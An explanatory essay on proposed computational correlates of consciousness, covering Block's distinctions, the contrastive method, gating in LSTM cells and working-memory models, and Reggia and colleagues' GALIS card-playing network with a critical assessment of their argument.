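# Gating, integrated information and self-models as proposed computational correlates of consciousness

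## What a computational correlate of consciousness is and what would disqualify one

A computational correlate of consciousness is a kind of information processing that accompanies conscious but not unconscious mental activity. For example, a driver on a familiar road can steer without noticing it while following a conversation closely. Researchers looking for computational correlates try to identify what the brain does with the conversation that it does not do with the steering. Their answer would describe a procedure rather than brain tissue, so it could in principle apply to machines and to animals with very different brains.

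Researchers have proposed many computational correlates of consciousness, including gating, integrated information and self-modelling. In gating, one part of a system controls what another part does. Integrated information is information that a whole system has but its separated parts lack. In self-modelling, a system maintains an internal model of itself. One objection to all three is that they also seem to occur without consciousness.

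The force of the objection depends on what "conscious" means. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separated two meanings that earlier arguments had conflated. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. There is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state, such as having a toothache or smelling coffee. Block admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and could only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gave speech the least weight so that chimpanzees could count as having access-conscious states.

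Block's main example was blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed they guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use the information unprompted. Block then imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge of a line comes to mind without any visual experience. That patient's perceptual state would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block knew of no real case. His example of phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness was a person absorbed in conversation while a pneumatic drill roars outside. On his reading, the person experiences the noise all along but gains access to it only on suddenly noticing it.

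A computational feature could therefore track access perfectly without showing whether it tracks experience. This matters in practice because most computational models of consciousness are designed to explain access.

### From neural to computational correlates

The older notion is the neural correlate, a phrase Francis Crick and Christof Koch introduced in 1990. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, gave the definition that most of the field adopted, which is based on minimal sufficiency. A system N is a correlate if its states suffice for the corresponding conscious states and no proper part of N would do. Chalmers excluded larger systems because the state of the entire brain suffices for any experience its owner has. He thought it too strict to require that a correlate also be necessary, since two different systems might each be enough for pain. Fink (2016),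 in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, stresses that a correlate in this sense need not be necessary.

Chalmers added that a correlation always holds over some range of cases and that this range has to be specified, which matters a good deal for counterexamples. Hardly anyone believes that a piece of temporal cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would still have visual experiences. Chalmers therefore distinguished a core correlate, which goes with consciousness while much of the rest of the brain works normally, from a total correlate, which includes every background condition and so guarantees the experience by itself.

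To find correlates, researchers mostly use the contrastive method, comparing conscious with unconscious processing while keeping everything else as equal as they can. The standard example is binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and what the viewer sees alternates between the two, although the images stay the same. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press bars to indicate what they saw, and recorded from single neurons while they did so. In the primary visual cortex, many cells kept responding to the image that the monkey was apparently not seeing. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, nearly all the relevant cells followed the reported percept. Chalmers took this as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the correlate is in the inferior temporal cortex rather than the primary visual cortex.

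Comparing conscious and unconscious conditions is informative only to the extent that the conditions otherwise match. An experimenter who makes a picture invisible by showing it more briefly has changed the stimulus as well as the experience, and *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* notes that the shorter exposure could be expected to affect unconscious processing too. Researchers therefore prefer methods that keep the stimulus the same.

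In *Computational correlates of consciousness* (2005), the psychologist Axel Cleeremans applied the method to computations instead of neurons. He defined computational correlates as the principles of information processing that distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. His own proposal had two parts. The first was the quality of a representation, meaning its strength, stability over time and distinctness from other representations, all of which come in degrees. The second was meta-representation, a system's capacity to represent its own representations.

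Reggia, Huang and Katz observed that, taken literally, this definition would include algorithms for symbolic logic. In *Exploring the Computational Explanatory Gap* (2017), they narrowed it to minimal mechanisms in neural networks, biological or artificial, that accompany conscious aspects of cognition but not unconscious ones. Under this last requirement, referred to below as the exclusivity condition, the mechanism must be absent from unconscious cognition. That is much harder to establish than a difference of degree, which Cleeremans's wording allows, where conscious cognition has more of some property.

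Neither version is a claim about causes. Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019) say in *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness* that "correlates" neither implies nor precludes causality. They also say that their modelling relates most closely to access consciousness. This is a more modest aim than that of the 2017 paper, which was to improve understanding of experience itself.

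*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a further restriction. A computational description does not qualify merely because an outside observer finds it useful or because it fits the system's outward behaviour. This applies to counterexamples as well as candidates. One can loosely describe a thermostat as modelling itself, but that description counts against self-modelling only once someone shows that the thermostat contains the model.

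### The five classes of candidate

Reggia, Huang and Katz sorted the candidates in the literature into five classes:

- **Representation:** how a network encodes information, for instance in activity patterns that settle and persist.
- **System-level properties:** features of the network as a whole, such as activity that spreads across many regions.
- **Self-modelling:** an internal model of the system's own body or states.
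- **Relations between states:** chiefly the relation in higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when another state is about it.
- **Cognitive control:** the executive processes that direct attention, set goals and manage working memory, the limited store that holds and manipulates information for seconds.

The authors placed their own suggestion, the top-down gating of working memory, under cognitive control. They drew it from a neural network that plays a card-matching game. They granted that it also comes close to the relational class, except that gates control other states instead of monitoring them as higher-order states do. Self-modelling has its own class.

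Integrated information is one of the system-level properties, but it is hard to classify as a computational correlate because integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in a physical system, and its proponents deny that an experience is a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that the theory could be recast in computational terms. A test of integrated information as a computational correlate would be testing something like that recast version, so a failure would not automatically count against the original theory.

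### Attractors and the lamprey's spinal cord

Reggia and colleagues concluded that no candidate had yet been shown to meet their exclusivity condition, and they worked through a few cases.

One proposed correlate is the attractor state. In a recurrent network, whose signals loop back, the pattern of active and inactive units changes from moment to moment. In networks that model working memory, the pattern eventually stops changing, and because nearby patterns drift towards it, mathematicians call it an attractor. Several theorists have proposed that these settled patterns are the ones that enter awareness. But a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also settles into an attractor. Cleeremans raised the same worry in 2005, arguing that if stability in time were all there is to consciousness, many physical systems would be conscious to some degree. Central pattern generators, the spinal circuits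 that produce the rhythms of movement, also have attractor states and appear to work without consciousness. The 2019 paper concludes that only certain types of attractor could qualify, but leaves open which.

Another case is the lamprey, a jawless fish. Experimenters can remove its spinal cord, place it in a bath containing an excitatory substance such as D-glutamate, and record motor nerve activity that resembles swimming, as *Entrainment Ranges for Chains of Forced Neural and Phase Oscillators* describes. The cord's circuits turn this unpatterned chemical input into bursts that alternate between left and right, and inhibition across the midline keeps the two sides out of step, according to *A synaptic mechanism for network synchrony*. The cord thus shows coordinated neural activity over a wide area without a brain. Reggia and colleagues thought such a cord was probably not conscious, so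 they judged that widespread activity alone cannot be a correlate.

The example disqualifies widespread activity alone as a correlate of consciousness, but little else. Global neuronal workspace theory, the best-known theory that relies on such activity, requires a sudden ignition that selects one piece of information and makes it flexibly available to many otherwise separate processes. A spinal cord repeating a swimming rhythm shows no sign of this ignition.

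The paper treats higher-order theories more briefly. It suggests that circuits in the human brainstem and spinal cord may process information in a similar second-order way, apparently without consciousness. For gating, integrated information and self-modelling, it says only that very similar points apply. It gives no cases for these three, so evidence from elsewhere is needed to decide whether the objection succeeds against them.

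### How anyone could know that consciousness is absent

A counterexample must have the feature and lack consciousness. The presence of the feature is usually easier to establish. The evidence that consciousness is absent varies greatly between three kinds of case: unconscious processing inside a conscious brain, nervous tissue or organisms that most people presume to have no experience, and artefacts or other physical systems.

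Conscious participants can report what they see. An experimenter masks a word or weakens a picture, the participant denies having seen it, and a forced choice shows that they took in some information about it anyway. These cases come closest to a controlled test because the same person also has conscious perceptions to compare. But they depend on the denial, which sceptics doubt. "I did not see it" may mean that the participant had no experience, or that they had one too faint to meet their own standard for saying "seen". *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* calls this the criterion problem and treats the resulting scepticism as a threat to the contrastive method itself.

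Whether a perception counts as conscious can depend on the measure used. *New methods, old questions* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people compared pressures on a finger and did better than chance while reporting no awareness of a difference. A subjective threshold relies on their reports and so classifies the perception as unconscious, whereas an objective threshold treats any above-chance discrimination as a sign of awareness and so classifies it as conscious. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025), in a response to a comment on *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, report that a shift in the observer's criterion leads researchers to misjudge conscious and unconscious processing at the same time.

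Even blindsight is in dispute. Phillips (2021) argues that the patients have degraded but conscious vision, which they fail to report because their criterion for reporting it is cautious. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that this would explain some of the studies, but reply that the criterion may be part of perception itself. A signal below it would then produce no experience to report.

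Theories of consciousness also draw the line between conscious and unconscious processing in different places. When a clearly visible stimulus fails to attract attention and signals go back and forth between visual areas without spreading further, workspace theory classes the processing as non-conscious. Recurrent processing theory classes it as conscious, because on that theory such looping signals are enough for experience. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) includes both positions in a comparison of five theories that their proponents helped to draw up. Workspace theory and recurrent processing theory agree that the first fast sweep of signals through the visual system, before any looping back, is unconscious. Finding a candidate feature in that sweep would therefore count against it more than finding it in masked perception generally.

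An isolated spinal cord cannot report experience, so we infer that it has none from human brains, where some parts appear to contribute directly to experience and others, such as the cerebellum, do not. This inference is reasonable, and the lamprey's cord is about as safe an example as we have of nervous tissue without experience. Whole animals are less safe examples. Proponents of recurrent processing theory think that the basic mechanism of experience could extend as far as insects, while higher-order theories take no position on which animals are conscious. A walking insect that gates its sensory signals is therefore a counterexample only if we assume that insects feel nothing.

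Someone could also answer the lamprey example by saying that gating correlates with consciousness only within an otherwise normal brain. An excised cord resembles the piece of cortex in Chalmers's jar, and a core correlate was never supposed to hold for isolated parts. Neuroscientists can give this reply, but it is a serious problem for those who hope to use a computational correlate as a criterion for animals and machines, which do not have the normal human background.

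Evidence about consciousness is weakest for artefacts. A computer's claim or denial of experience settles little, and we can't reason from shared biology. Cleeremans mentions the view that even if people built conscious machines, they could never decide whether the machines had experiences. Theory doesn't settle the question either. Workspace theorists hold that a machine could in principle have the architecture of conscious processing. More generally, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out, anyone who thinks a certain computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness must accept that other hardware running it would be conscious. If a simple program has the proposed feature, a defender of the theory can say that the program is slightly conscious. Most people find that incredible, and their disbelief is the main evidence in such cases.

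A merely imagined machine should not disqualify a proposed correlate. Block thought it conceivable, though very controversial, that a robot could be computationally identical to a person and have no experience. If such a robot counted as a counterexample, it would disqualify every computational correlate. Chalmers excludes such cases for neural correlates by considering only what can happen under the actual laws of nature, and the same limit seems right for computational correlates.

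### What a counterexample defeats

If a feature F is sufficient for consciousness, then every system with F is conscious, so a single unconscious system with F would refute the claim. That system would be no evidence about whether F is necessary. Refuting the claim that F is necessary would take a conscious state without F. For example, muscles use oxygen and are not conscious, so using oxygen is not sufficient for consciousness, yet a human brain deprived of oxygen soon loses consciousness.

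The exclusivity condition requires the feature to be sufficient for consciousness, so consciousness must occur wherever the feature does. A candidate that fails this condition is not a computational correlate in the strict 2017 sense. It may still be one of several ingredients of consciousness, or a narrower version of it may pass. It may also remain a correlate in Cleeremans's looser sense, if conscious processing reliably has more of it than unconscious processing.

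But failing to rule out a feature as an ingredient of consciousness is only weak evidence that it is one. Human brains gate signals, combine information and keep track of their own bodies more or less continuously, so these features would be present whenever a person is conscious, whether or not consciousness needed them.

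## How gating works, in single units and in whole networks

In most neural network models, a gate works by multiplication. Each unit has an activity *a*, a number it normally sends to other units. When a gate with value *g* controls the unit, those units receive *g* × *a* instead. A gate at 0 blocks the signal, a gate at 1 lets it through unchanged and a gate at 0.5 halves it.

Ordinary connections also multiply signals, because each has a weight that makes the signal stronger or weaker. But weights usually change only when the network learns, whereas a gate's value is the activity of another part of the network and can change from moment to moment. Gating also differs from simple inhibition, in which one unit subtracts from another's input. Subtracting 5 cancels an input of 5 but only reduces an input of 8 to 3, while a closed gate blocks both.

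Gating in this sense requires very little. Models that use it differ mainly in what sets the gate and how much of the network the gate controls.

### A memory cell with three gates

The best-known gated unit is the long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 so that a network could retain information over many steps. The original cell had an input gate and an output gate. Felix Gers and colleagues later added a forget gate, producing the version now in general use.

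At each step *t*, the cell receives an input *x* and the previous output *h* of the layer it belongs to. It uses them to compute a value for each gate and a candidate, which is the new value that it might store:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

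Here *f*, *i* and *o* are the forget, input and output gates. The network learns the numbers *W*, *U* and *b* in training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The cell then updates its stored value *c* and its output *h*:

$$c_t = f_t \times c_{t-1} + i_t \times \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \times \tanh(c_t)$$

Suppose that the cell starts empty and that its gates are fully open or fully shut. It can then store 0.8, hold it while something irrelevant arrives, and overwrite it with −0.5:

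| Step | Candidate | Forget gate | Input gate | Stored value | Output gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) = 0.8 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Overwrite | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 1 | −0.46 |

The forget gate's name is misleading, since a value of 1 makes the cell keep its contents. In the storing step the cell contains 0.8, but the rest of the network can't use it yet because the output gate is shut. If the forget and input gates had both been open in the last step, the cell would have added the new value to the old one and ended up with 0.3.

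Real gates never reach exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values, and the difference matters over long periods. With a forget gate at 0.99 and the input gate shut, a stored value of 0.8 falls to about 0.29 after a hundred steps.

### Gates on human working memory

Human working memory has a similar problem. Someone keeping a phone number in mind must not lose it when a colleague starts talking, but must be able to update it if the colleague corrects a digit. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* explains that gating models handle these opposing demands with a gate between perception and memory, which opens to let new information in and closes to protect what is already there.

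An influential model of this kind comes from O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*. In their model the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds the information. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex, operate the gate. They do this indirectly:

1. By default, the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus, a structure that exchanges signals with the cortex in a loop. The gate is shut, and the prefrontal cortex keeps its current contents.
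2. "Go" cells in the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, suppress this inhibition.
3. The thalamus becomes more active and allows the connected patch of prefrontal cortex to take in new information.
4. "NoGo" cells in the striatum have the opposite effect and help to keep the gate shut.

Many such loops run in parallel, so one patch of cortex can update while another keeps its contents. This is useful in one of the tasks on which O'Reilly and Frank tested the model. Digits and letters appear one at a time, and the target is an A followed by an X if the latest digit was a 1, or a B followed by a Y if it was a 2. The player has to remember the digit for a long time while replacing the letter at every step. With only one gate for the whole memory, each new letter would either displace the digit or not be stored.

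O'Reilly and Frank also wanted to explain what decides when to open the gates. Earlier models often left this to an unexplained executive, in effect a little person inside the head. In O'Reilly and Frank's model, the basal ganglia use simulated dopamine signals, which depend on reward, to learn when to open the gates.

The gating described so far is input gating, which determines what enters working memory. Output gating determines which stored items influence behaviour. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, looked for output gating in 22 adult volunteers. On each trial, the volunteers saw a number, a letter and a symbol in an unpredictable order. The number determined which of the other items mattered: 1 meant the symbol, 2 the letter and 3 both. The volunteers then pressed a left or right button to indicate where the relevant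 item or items appeared on an answer screen.

If the number came first, a volunteer could store just the item needed, which is input gating. If the number came last, the volunteer had to store both items and then select from memory, which is output gating. Storing two items is harder than storing one, so the researchers used the trials with a 3, which always required both items, to separate the difficulty of selecting from the difficulty of remembering more.

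Volunteers responded more slowly when the number came last. They were slowest when they then had to use one stored item and ignore the other, slower even than when they had to use both. This is a little surprising, since using both items would seem to involve more selection. Chatham and colleagues suggest that opening one gate while keeping another shut may create a conflict, or that the NoGo signal may slow the response.

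They also examined the spread of response times, using an analogy with driving. A longer route adds about the same time to every trip, while red lights add nothing to some trips and a lot to others. When volunteers had to select a single item, their slowest responses slowed disproportionately, as one would expect if a gate sometimes opened late.

The volunteers also did the task in an MRI scanner, with a pause before the answer screen so that preparing to press a button could not explain the results. A region of the lateral prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to a number that came last, and its activity became more closely coupled with that of the caudate, part of the striatum. The researchers compared brain activity with response times from a separate session. People with more activity in the prefrontal region responded faster on average, while those with more activity in the caudate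 had a less pronounced tail of slow responses. These correlations had a magnitude of about 0.5.

The results fit a division of labour in which the prefrontal cortex maintains the rule and the striatum does the gating, but they are far from proving it. With 22 people, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.76. Closer coupling between the two regions was also associated with more very slow responses, which a gating account does not obviously predict. Overall activity in the caudate did not increase when the number came last. Chatham and colleagues point out that this could depend on the balance of Go and NoGo cells, which have opposite effects. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test with a scanner.

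Later work has given mixed support. In *Multiple gates on working memory* (2015), Chatham and Badre conclude that key evidence supports a role for the basal ganglia in input gating, in output gating and in freeing space taken up by items that no longer matter. These roles resemble those of the LSTM's gates. In *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* (2021), Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found different signals when people switched an input gate, an output gate or a gate on motor responses. These signals occurred in time windows that partly overlapped.

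Other researchers have used a task in which people compare each new item with one in memory and sometimes also have to replace the stored item. In *Decomposing working memory subprocesses with the reference-back paradigm*, Nir-Cohen and colleagues scanned people doing this task. The basal ganglia became more active when people opened the gate but not when they closed it. The lack of a response at closing may not count much against O'Reilly and Frank's model, because in that model the gate is shut by default. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, which used a more powerful scanner, found activity in the right thalamus at gate opening but no clear signal in the basal ganglia, though it used fewer trials than usual and could have missed one.

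### GALIS, a network that plays a card game

GALIS uses gates to control whole networks. In *Engineering neural systems for high-level problem solving*, Sylvester and Reggia (2016) tested it on a version of the card game Memory, or Concentration. The cards start face down. Each round, the player turns over two cards, removing them if they match and turning them back over if they don't. The goal is to remove all the cards in as few rounds as possible.

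In GALIS, a control module directs a second part that handles vision, memory and pointing. Separate visual pathways carry information about a card's picture and its position. Working memory, a recurrent network, then links the two by storing each combination of picture and position as an attractor.

It learns these attractors by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connections between units that are active together. In its simplest form, the rule increases the connection from unit *j* to unit *i* by

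$$\Delta w_{ij} = p_i \times p_j$$

where *p* is the pattern that the network is storing. A single exposure is enough. If the network later receives only the picture, its activity settles into the whole pattern and so supplies the position as well. It can also go from position to picture. The memories decay over time, which makes room for new ones.

The control module contains another recurrent network, the instruction sequence memory. Each of its attractors is an instruction that specifies which gates should be open. The network also has to move from one instruction to the next, so it needs a different learning rule. If *p* is the current instruction and *q* is the next one, the rule is roughly

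$$\Delta w_{ij} = q_i \times p_j$$

Activity in pattern *p* now pushes the network towards *q*. Sylvester says in his doctoral dissertation, *Neurocomputational Methods for Autonomous Cognitive Control*, that this makes it possible to "program" a network by changing what is in its memory. GALIS has short programs for when no cards, one card or two cards are face up.

The instructions act on the rest of the system through nine gates:

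| Number of gates | What they control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the agent points at a card |
| 2 | Whether the picture and the position of a card enter working memory (one gate each) |
| 1 | Whether working memory learns |
| 3 | Comparison and manipulation of what working memory contains |
| 1 | Whether visual attention moves to a new position |
| 1 | Whether the control module switches to another sequence of instructions |

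Suppose that 16 cards are on the table and that GALIS has already seen a striped card at the right-hand end of the second row. A successful round would go roughly like this:

1. No card is face up, so the control module runs the instructions for that situation. It opens the gate on pointing, and the agent selects the card in the top left corner. The card has stripes.
2. The control module switches to its instructions for one card face up. The picture of the stripes reaches working memory, whose activity settles into the stored combination of stripes and second row, right-hand end.
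3. Attention moves to that position. The gate on pointing opens again, and the agent selects the card there.
4. The cards match and leave the table.

If working memory contained no other striped card, the agent would have to guess in step 3. After a mismatch, both cards go face down, and working memory records their pictures and positions for later rounds.

The gate on pointing works like the simple gate described at the start. It multiplies the output of every unit in the motor module by the same number. When that number is 0, the motor module can be active without producing any movement.

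### What the scores show

GALIS cleared all the cards in each of hundreds of randomly generated games. To compare it with people, its designers averaged the number of rounds it took over 200 runs and had 34 volunteers play the same game. The last two columns of the table give reference values that assume each picture appears on exactly two cards.

| Cards | GALIS, mean rounds | People, mean rounds | Most rounds needed with perfect memory | Mean rounds with no memory |
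|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7 | 16 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 11 | 36 |
| 16 | 21.2 | 18.9 | 15 | 64 |

The reference points follow from the rules of the game. When *k* pairs are left, two cards chosen at random match with probability 1/(2*k* − 1). A player who remembers nothing therefore needs an average of 2*k* − 1 rounds to remove the next pair, and *n*² rounds to remove all *n* pairs. A player who remembers every card and plays sensibly needs at most 2*n* − 1 rounds.

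Both GALIS and the volunteers did far better than chance, so both made good use of memory. But both needed more rounds on average than a perfect player would need even in the worst case. Fading memories are an obvious reason for GALIS. The volunteers may have forgotten cards too, or they may have played inefficiently. With 8 and 16 cards, GALIS needed about a tenth more rounds than the volunteers, and with 12 cards it needed slightly fewer.

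The match is weaker evidence for gating than it may seem. Reggia and colleagues say that the model resembled people when its parameters were set appropriately. One of these parameters, the rate at which working memory decays, has a large effect on the score. Almost any model that forgets would also need more rounds as the number of cards increases.

Sylvester and Reggia also compared GALIS with a conventional symbolic program, and its performance matched both the program's and the volunteers'. So we can't infer from a player's score whether the player uses neural gates, ordinary computer code or something else. We also can't infer what the player is aware of, so the score has little direct bearing on the claim that top-down gating accompanies consciousness.

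GALIS shows that neural networks can carry out a task with several steps by gating one another, without a symbolic program controlling them. This is an achievement because planning and control had been much easier to build with symbolic methods. However, the designers loaded the instructions for the card game in advance, so the model does not explain how a person works out what to do. Sylvester's dissertation describes an extension in which models refine their instructions in response to feedback.

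Reggia and colleagues also find it troublesome that the card-matching model lacks an adequate way to erase items on purpose, as a person does when clearing the numbers from one sum before starting the next. They add that the model can't build or reason with structured information, such as the digits of an answer in mental arithmetic. To find out whether the same mechanisms could do more, they turned to a robot that learns tasks by watching people. In *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating*, Reggia, Katz and Davis (2018) describe how the robot infers a demonstrator's goal and keeps its interpretation in working memory. The robot's reasoning ran on conventional software, which they were trying to replace with neural networks.

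### Gating units and gating modules

An LSTM layer and GALIS both multiply activities by gates, but they organise the gates differently. In an LSTM layer, each cell has its own. A layer of 100 cells computes 300 gate values at every step, and one cell can overwrite its contents while its neighbour holds on. Many language models also gate individual units. In GALIS, a single value opens or closes the output of a whole module. If **a** is the list of activities in a module, the two arrangements are

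$$\text{units: } (g_1 a_1,\ g_2 a_2,\ \dots,\ g_n a_n) \qquad\qquad \text{module: } (g a_1,\ g a_2,\ \dots,\ g a_n)$$

The module gate can only make the whole pattern of activities available or unavailable, or scale it up or down; it can't change their relative strengths. Something similar may happen when a person hears the word "elephant" and either repeats it or listens silently. The brain could analyse the word the same way in both cases, while a gate determines whether the areas that produce speech become active.

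Reggia and colleagues propose the gating of modules, not individual units, as a correlate of consciousness. Specifically, they mean the control of working memory by an executive system that is pursuing a goal. This is a substantial restriction, but the boundary between unit and module gating is not sharp. If all the output gates in an LSTM layer took the same value, they would act as a module gate. O'Reilly and Frank's model falls somewhere in between, because each of its gates controls one patch of prefrontal cortex. The definition therefore can't depend only on how many units a gate controls. It must also consider what sets the gate, which in GALIS is a stored procedure for reaching a goal.

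### Control and monitoring

A gate controls another network by changing what it stores, learns or sends out. A network can also monitor another without controlling it. Some models inspired by higher-order theories of consciousness contain a network that learns to represent another network's internal states, for example to bet on whether the other network's answer is correct. The betting network has information about the answer but need not change it.

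The difference is easy to state mathematically. Let *a* be the state of a network, *x* its input and *F* the rule that produces its next state. A monitor computes something from *a* and leaves the rule as it was:

$$m_t = M(a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = F(a_t, x_t)$$

With control, the gate *g* enters the rule itself:

$$a_{t+1} = F(a_t, x_t, g_t)$$

An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by intervening. Switching off a pure monitor would make no difference to the network that it monitors. Holding the learning gate of GALIS shut would leave the agent unable to remember any new cards. (A gate on a module's output is a slightly different case, because it need not alter the module's own state. It still changes what the module does to everything else.)

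Good control usually requires some monitoring. The control module in GALIS has to track how many cards are face up and whether a picture matches one in memory, or it would run the wrong instructions. But a timer could control a gate without any monitoring, by opening it every ten steps regardless of what was behind it. This would be gating in the broad sense, although the timer would not represent the state it controlled. A higher-order theory requires such a representation, so the timer would be a potential counterexample to the claim that gating in general is a correlate of consciousness, but not to a higher-order theory.

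## Why gating has been proposed as a correlate of consciousness

Any case for gating as a correlate of consciousness has to rest on what particular gates do, because a timer that opens a gate every ten steps does nothing that suggests awareness. Researchers have made two such cases, one about the gates through which an executive system controls working memory and the other about the thalamus, which may determine what people become aware of seeing, hearing or feeling. The two cases rest on separate evidence, though they are easy to confuse because both are described in terms of gates.

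### The argument from working memory

Reggia and colleagues developed the first case between 2017 and 2019. It has three premises:

1. People are conscious of storing, manipulating and recalling information in working memory, and they can report doing so.
2. Conscious experience includes thinking, over and above sensations, emotions and mental images.
3. Top-down gating carries out the operations of working memory.

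Some researchers conclude that top-down gating may be a computational correlate of consciousness, and that controlling its own memory in this way may give a system a sense of agency.

The first premise fits everyday experience. One of their examples is subtracting 196 from 425 without writing anything down. Most people can describe the steps as they go, such as borrowing a 1 from the next column, and would struggle to do a second sum at the same time. Psychologists regard slow, serial processing of this kind as typical of conscious thought, whereas unconscious processing is fast and can handle several tasks at once. Reggia and colleagues chose working memory because there is wide agreement that it is conscious, while for much of the rest of cognition nobody is sure. (Experiments on working memory without awareness have since put that agreement under strain.)

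People report the steps of the sum, but nobody reports opening a gate. This doesn't refute the argument, since a correlate only has to accompany conscious activity, whether or not we notice it. But a mental sum also involves unconscious processing. After borrowing, for example, a person has to take 6 from 15, and for most adults the answer simply comes to mind. They are aware of the 9 but not of the process that retrieved it. We therefore can't tell from the first premise whether gating belongs to the conscious or the unconscious part of the sum.

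The first premise also relies on reports, which are evidence of access consciousness. The second premise, which rests on a view called cognitive phenomenology, is meant to connect the argument to experience. If two people hear the same sentence in a foreign language and only one understands it, supporters of this view think that they have different experiences and that the difference is not sensory. Opponents hold that all experience is ultimately sensory. They can say that the person who understands the sentence also has images or inner speech that the other lacks, or hears separate words where the other hears continuous sound.

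Reggia and colleagues side with the supporters, but they say that they are assuming the view rather than arguing for it, and that their main results don't depend on it. Even if all experience were sensory, computational models could still show how unconscious thinking contributes to conscious sensations. The research programme could then continue, but gating would be one of the unconscious contributors and not a correlate of consciousness.

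Even if cognitive phenomenology is true, it may not do much to support gating as a correlate of consciousness. It implies that some thoughts feel like something, but not that the control of memory is responsible for the feeling. The listener understands the foreign sentence without deliberate effort, and the example would work just as well if she forgot the sentence immediately.

The experiments on input and output gating in the human brain give the third premise some support, though they left it uncertain which structures perform the gating. Reggia and colleagues leave open whether gating works through direct connections between areas of cortex, indirect routes through the basal ganglia and thalamus, or synchronised rhythms.

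The suggestion about agency has some intuitive appeal, but it is the least developed part of the argument. A tune stuck in someone's head feels intrusive partly because they can't get rid of it, which suggests that control over what is in mind affects how it feels. But the tune is still fully conscious. A system can also control its memory without any sense of doing so. GALIS, for example, controls its memory, but nothing in it represents the changes as its own doing. A sense of agency seems to need such a representation, so it would depend on self-modelling at least as much as on gating.

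### How much the argument claims

In 2018, Reggia and colleagues used "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness and described their research as a credible route to a phenomenally conscious machine. A year later, they wrote that they were not trying to build such a machine. They conceded that, strictly, their results are relevant only to "cognitive consciousness" or to consciousness defined by its function, such as access consciousness.

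Under Block's definition, a perceptual state is access-conscious if its content reaches an executive system that can use it to control reasoning and behaviour. An executive system that gates working memory determines which contents are available for these purposes, so we would expect gating and access consciousness, defined this way, to go together. The concession therefore makes the claim more plausible but less of a discovery, because the executive system is already part of the definition.

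Reggia and colleagues still hope that the work will eventually help explain experience. They think progress has been slow partly because nobody understands well how the brain's networks produce step-by-step reasoning, a problem they call the computational explanatory gap. They compare the situation to the study of life in the nineteenth century, when many scientists believed that living things contained a vital force beyond physics and chemistry. That belief faded as biologists explained inheritance, metabolism and reproduction, even though there is still no agreed definition of life. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because the vitalists were mostly puzzled by how organisms could do certain things, which mechanisms can explain, and it is less obvious that experience is something a system does.

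### Reading correlates off a model

Most computational work on consciousness starts with a supposed correlate, such as a global workspace or a self-model, and builds a system that has it. Reggia and colleagues instead first built a model of a process they took to be conscious, the control of working memory in the card game, and then asked which mechanisms the model needed. In 2019 they named two mechanisms besides top-down gating.

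The first is the itinerant attractor sequence, in which a network settles into one attractor for a while, then moves to the next, as the instruction memory in GALIS does. Reggia and colleagues note that a thought apparently has to last about 100 milliseconds to become conscious, and such a sequence allows this while still letting one thought follow another. They restrict the proposal to learned states used in reasoning and problem solving, which would exclude a marble at the bottom of a bowl and the inborn circuits that produce rhythmic movement.

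The second candidate is very fast weight change. Working memory can store something after a single presentation and lose it seconds later, whereas long-term memory needs time to consolidate and often needs repetition. The model gets this speed from its one-step Hebbian rule. Speed alone seems an unlikely mark of consciousness, since any computer can store a number in one step. The fast weight change would also need to be tied to a particular use.

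An advantage of starting from the model is that the researchers did not choose the mechanisms to fit a theory of consciousness. However, they looked for mechanisms that were critical to the model and distinguished it from other contemporary neural networks, whereas a correlate of consciousness has to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Most of the networks in that comparison were never models of unconscious thought. A closer test would be to model an unconscious skill in the same way, such as steering along a familiar road, and see whether the model could manage without top-down gates. Reggia and colleagues say that the goal-directed control of working memory is very different from most unconscious sensory processing and low-level movement, and they think it highly likely that the mechanisms will turn out to differ too, but they present no comparison to support this prediction.

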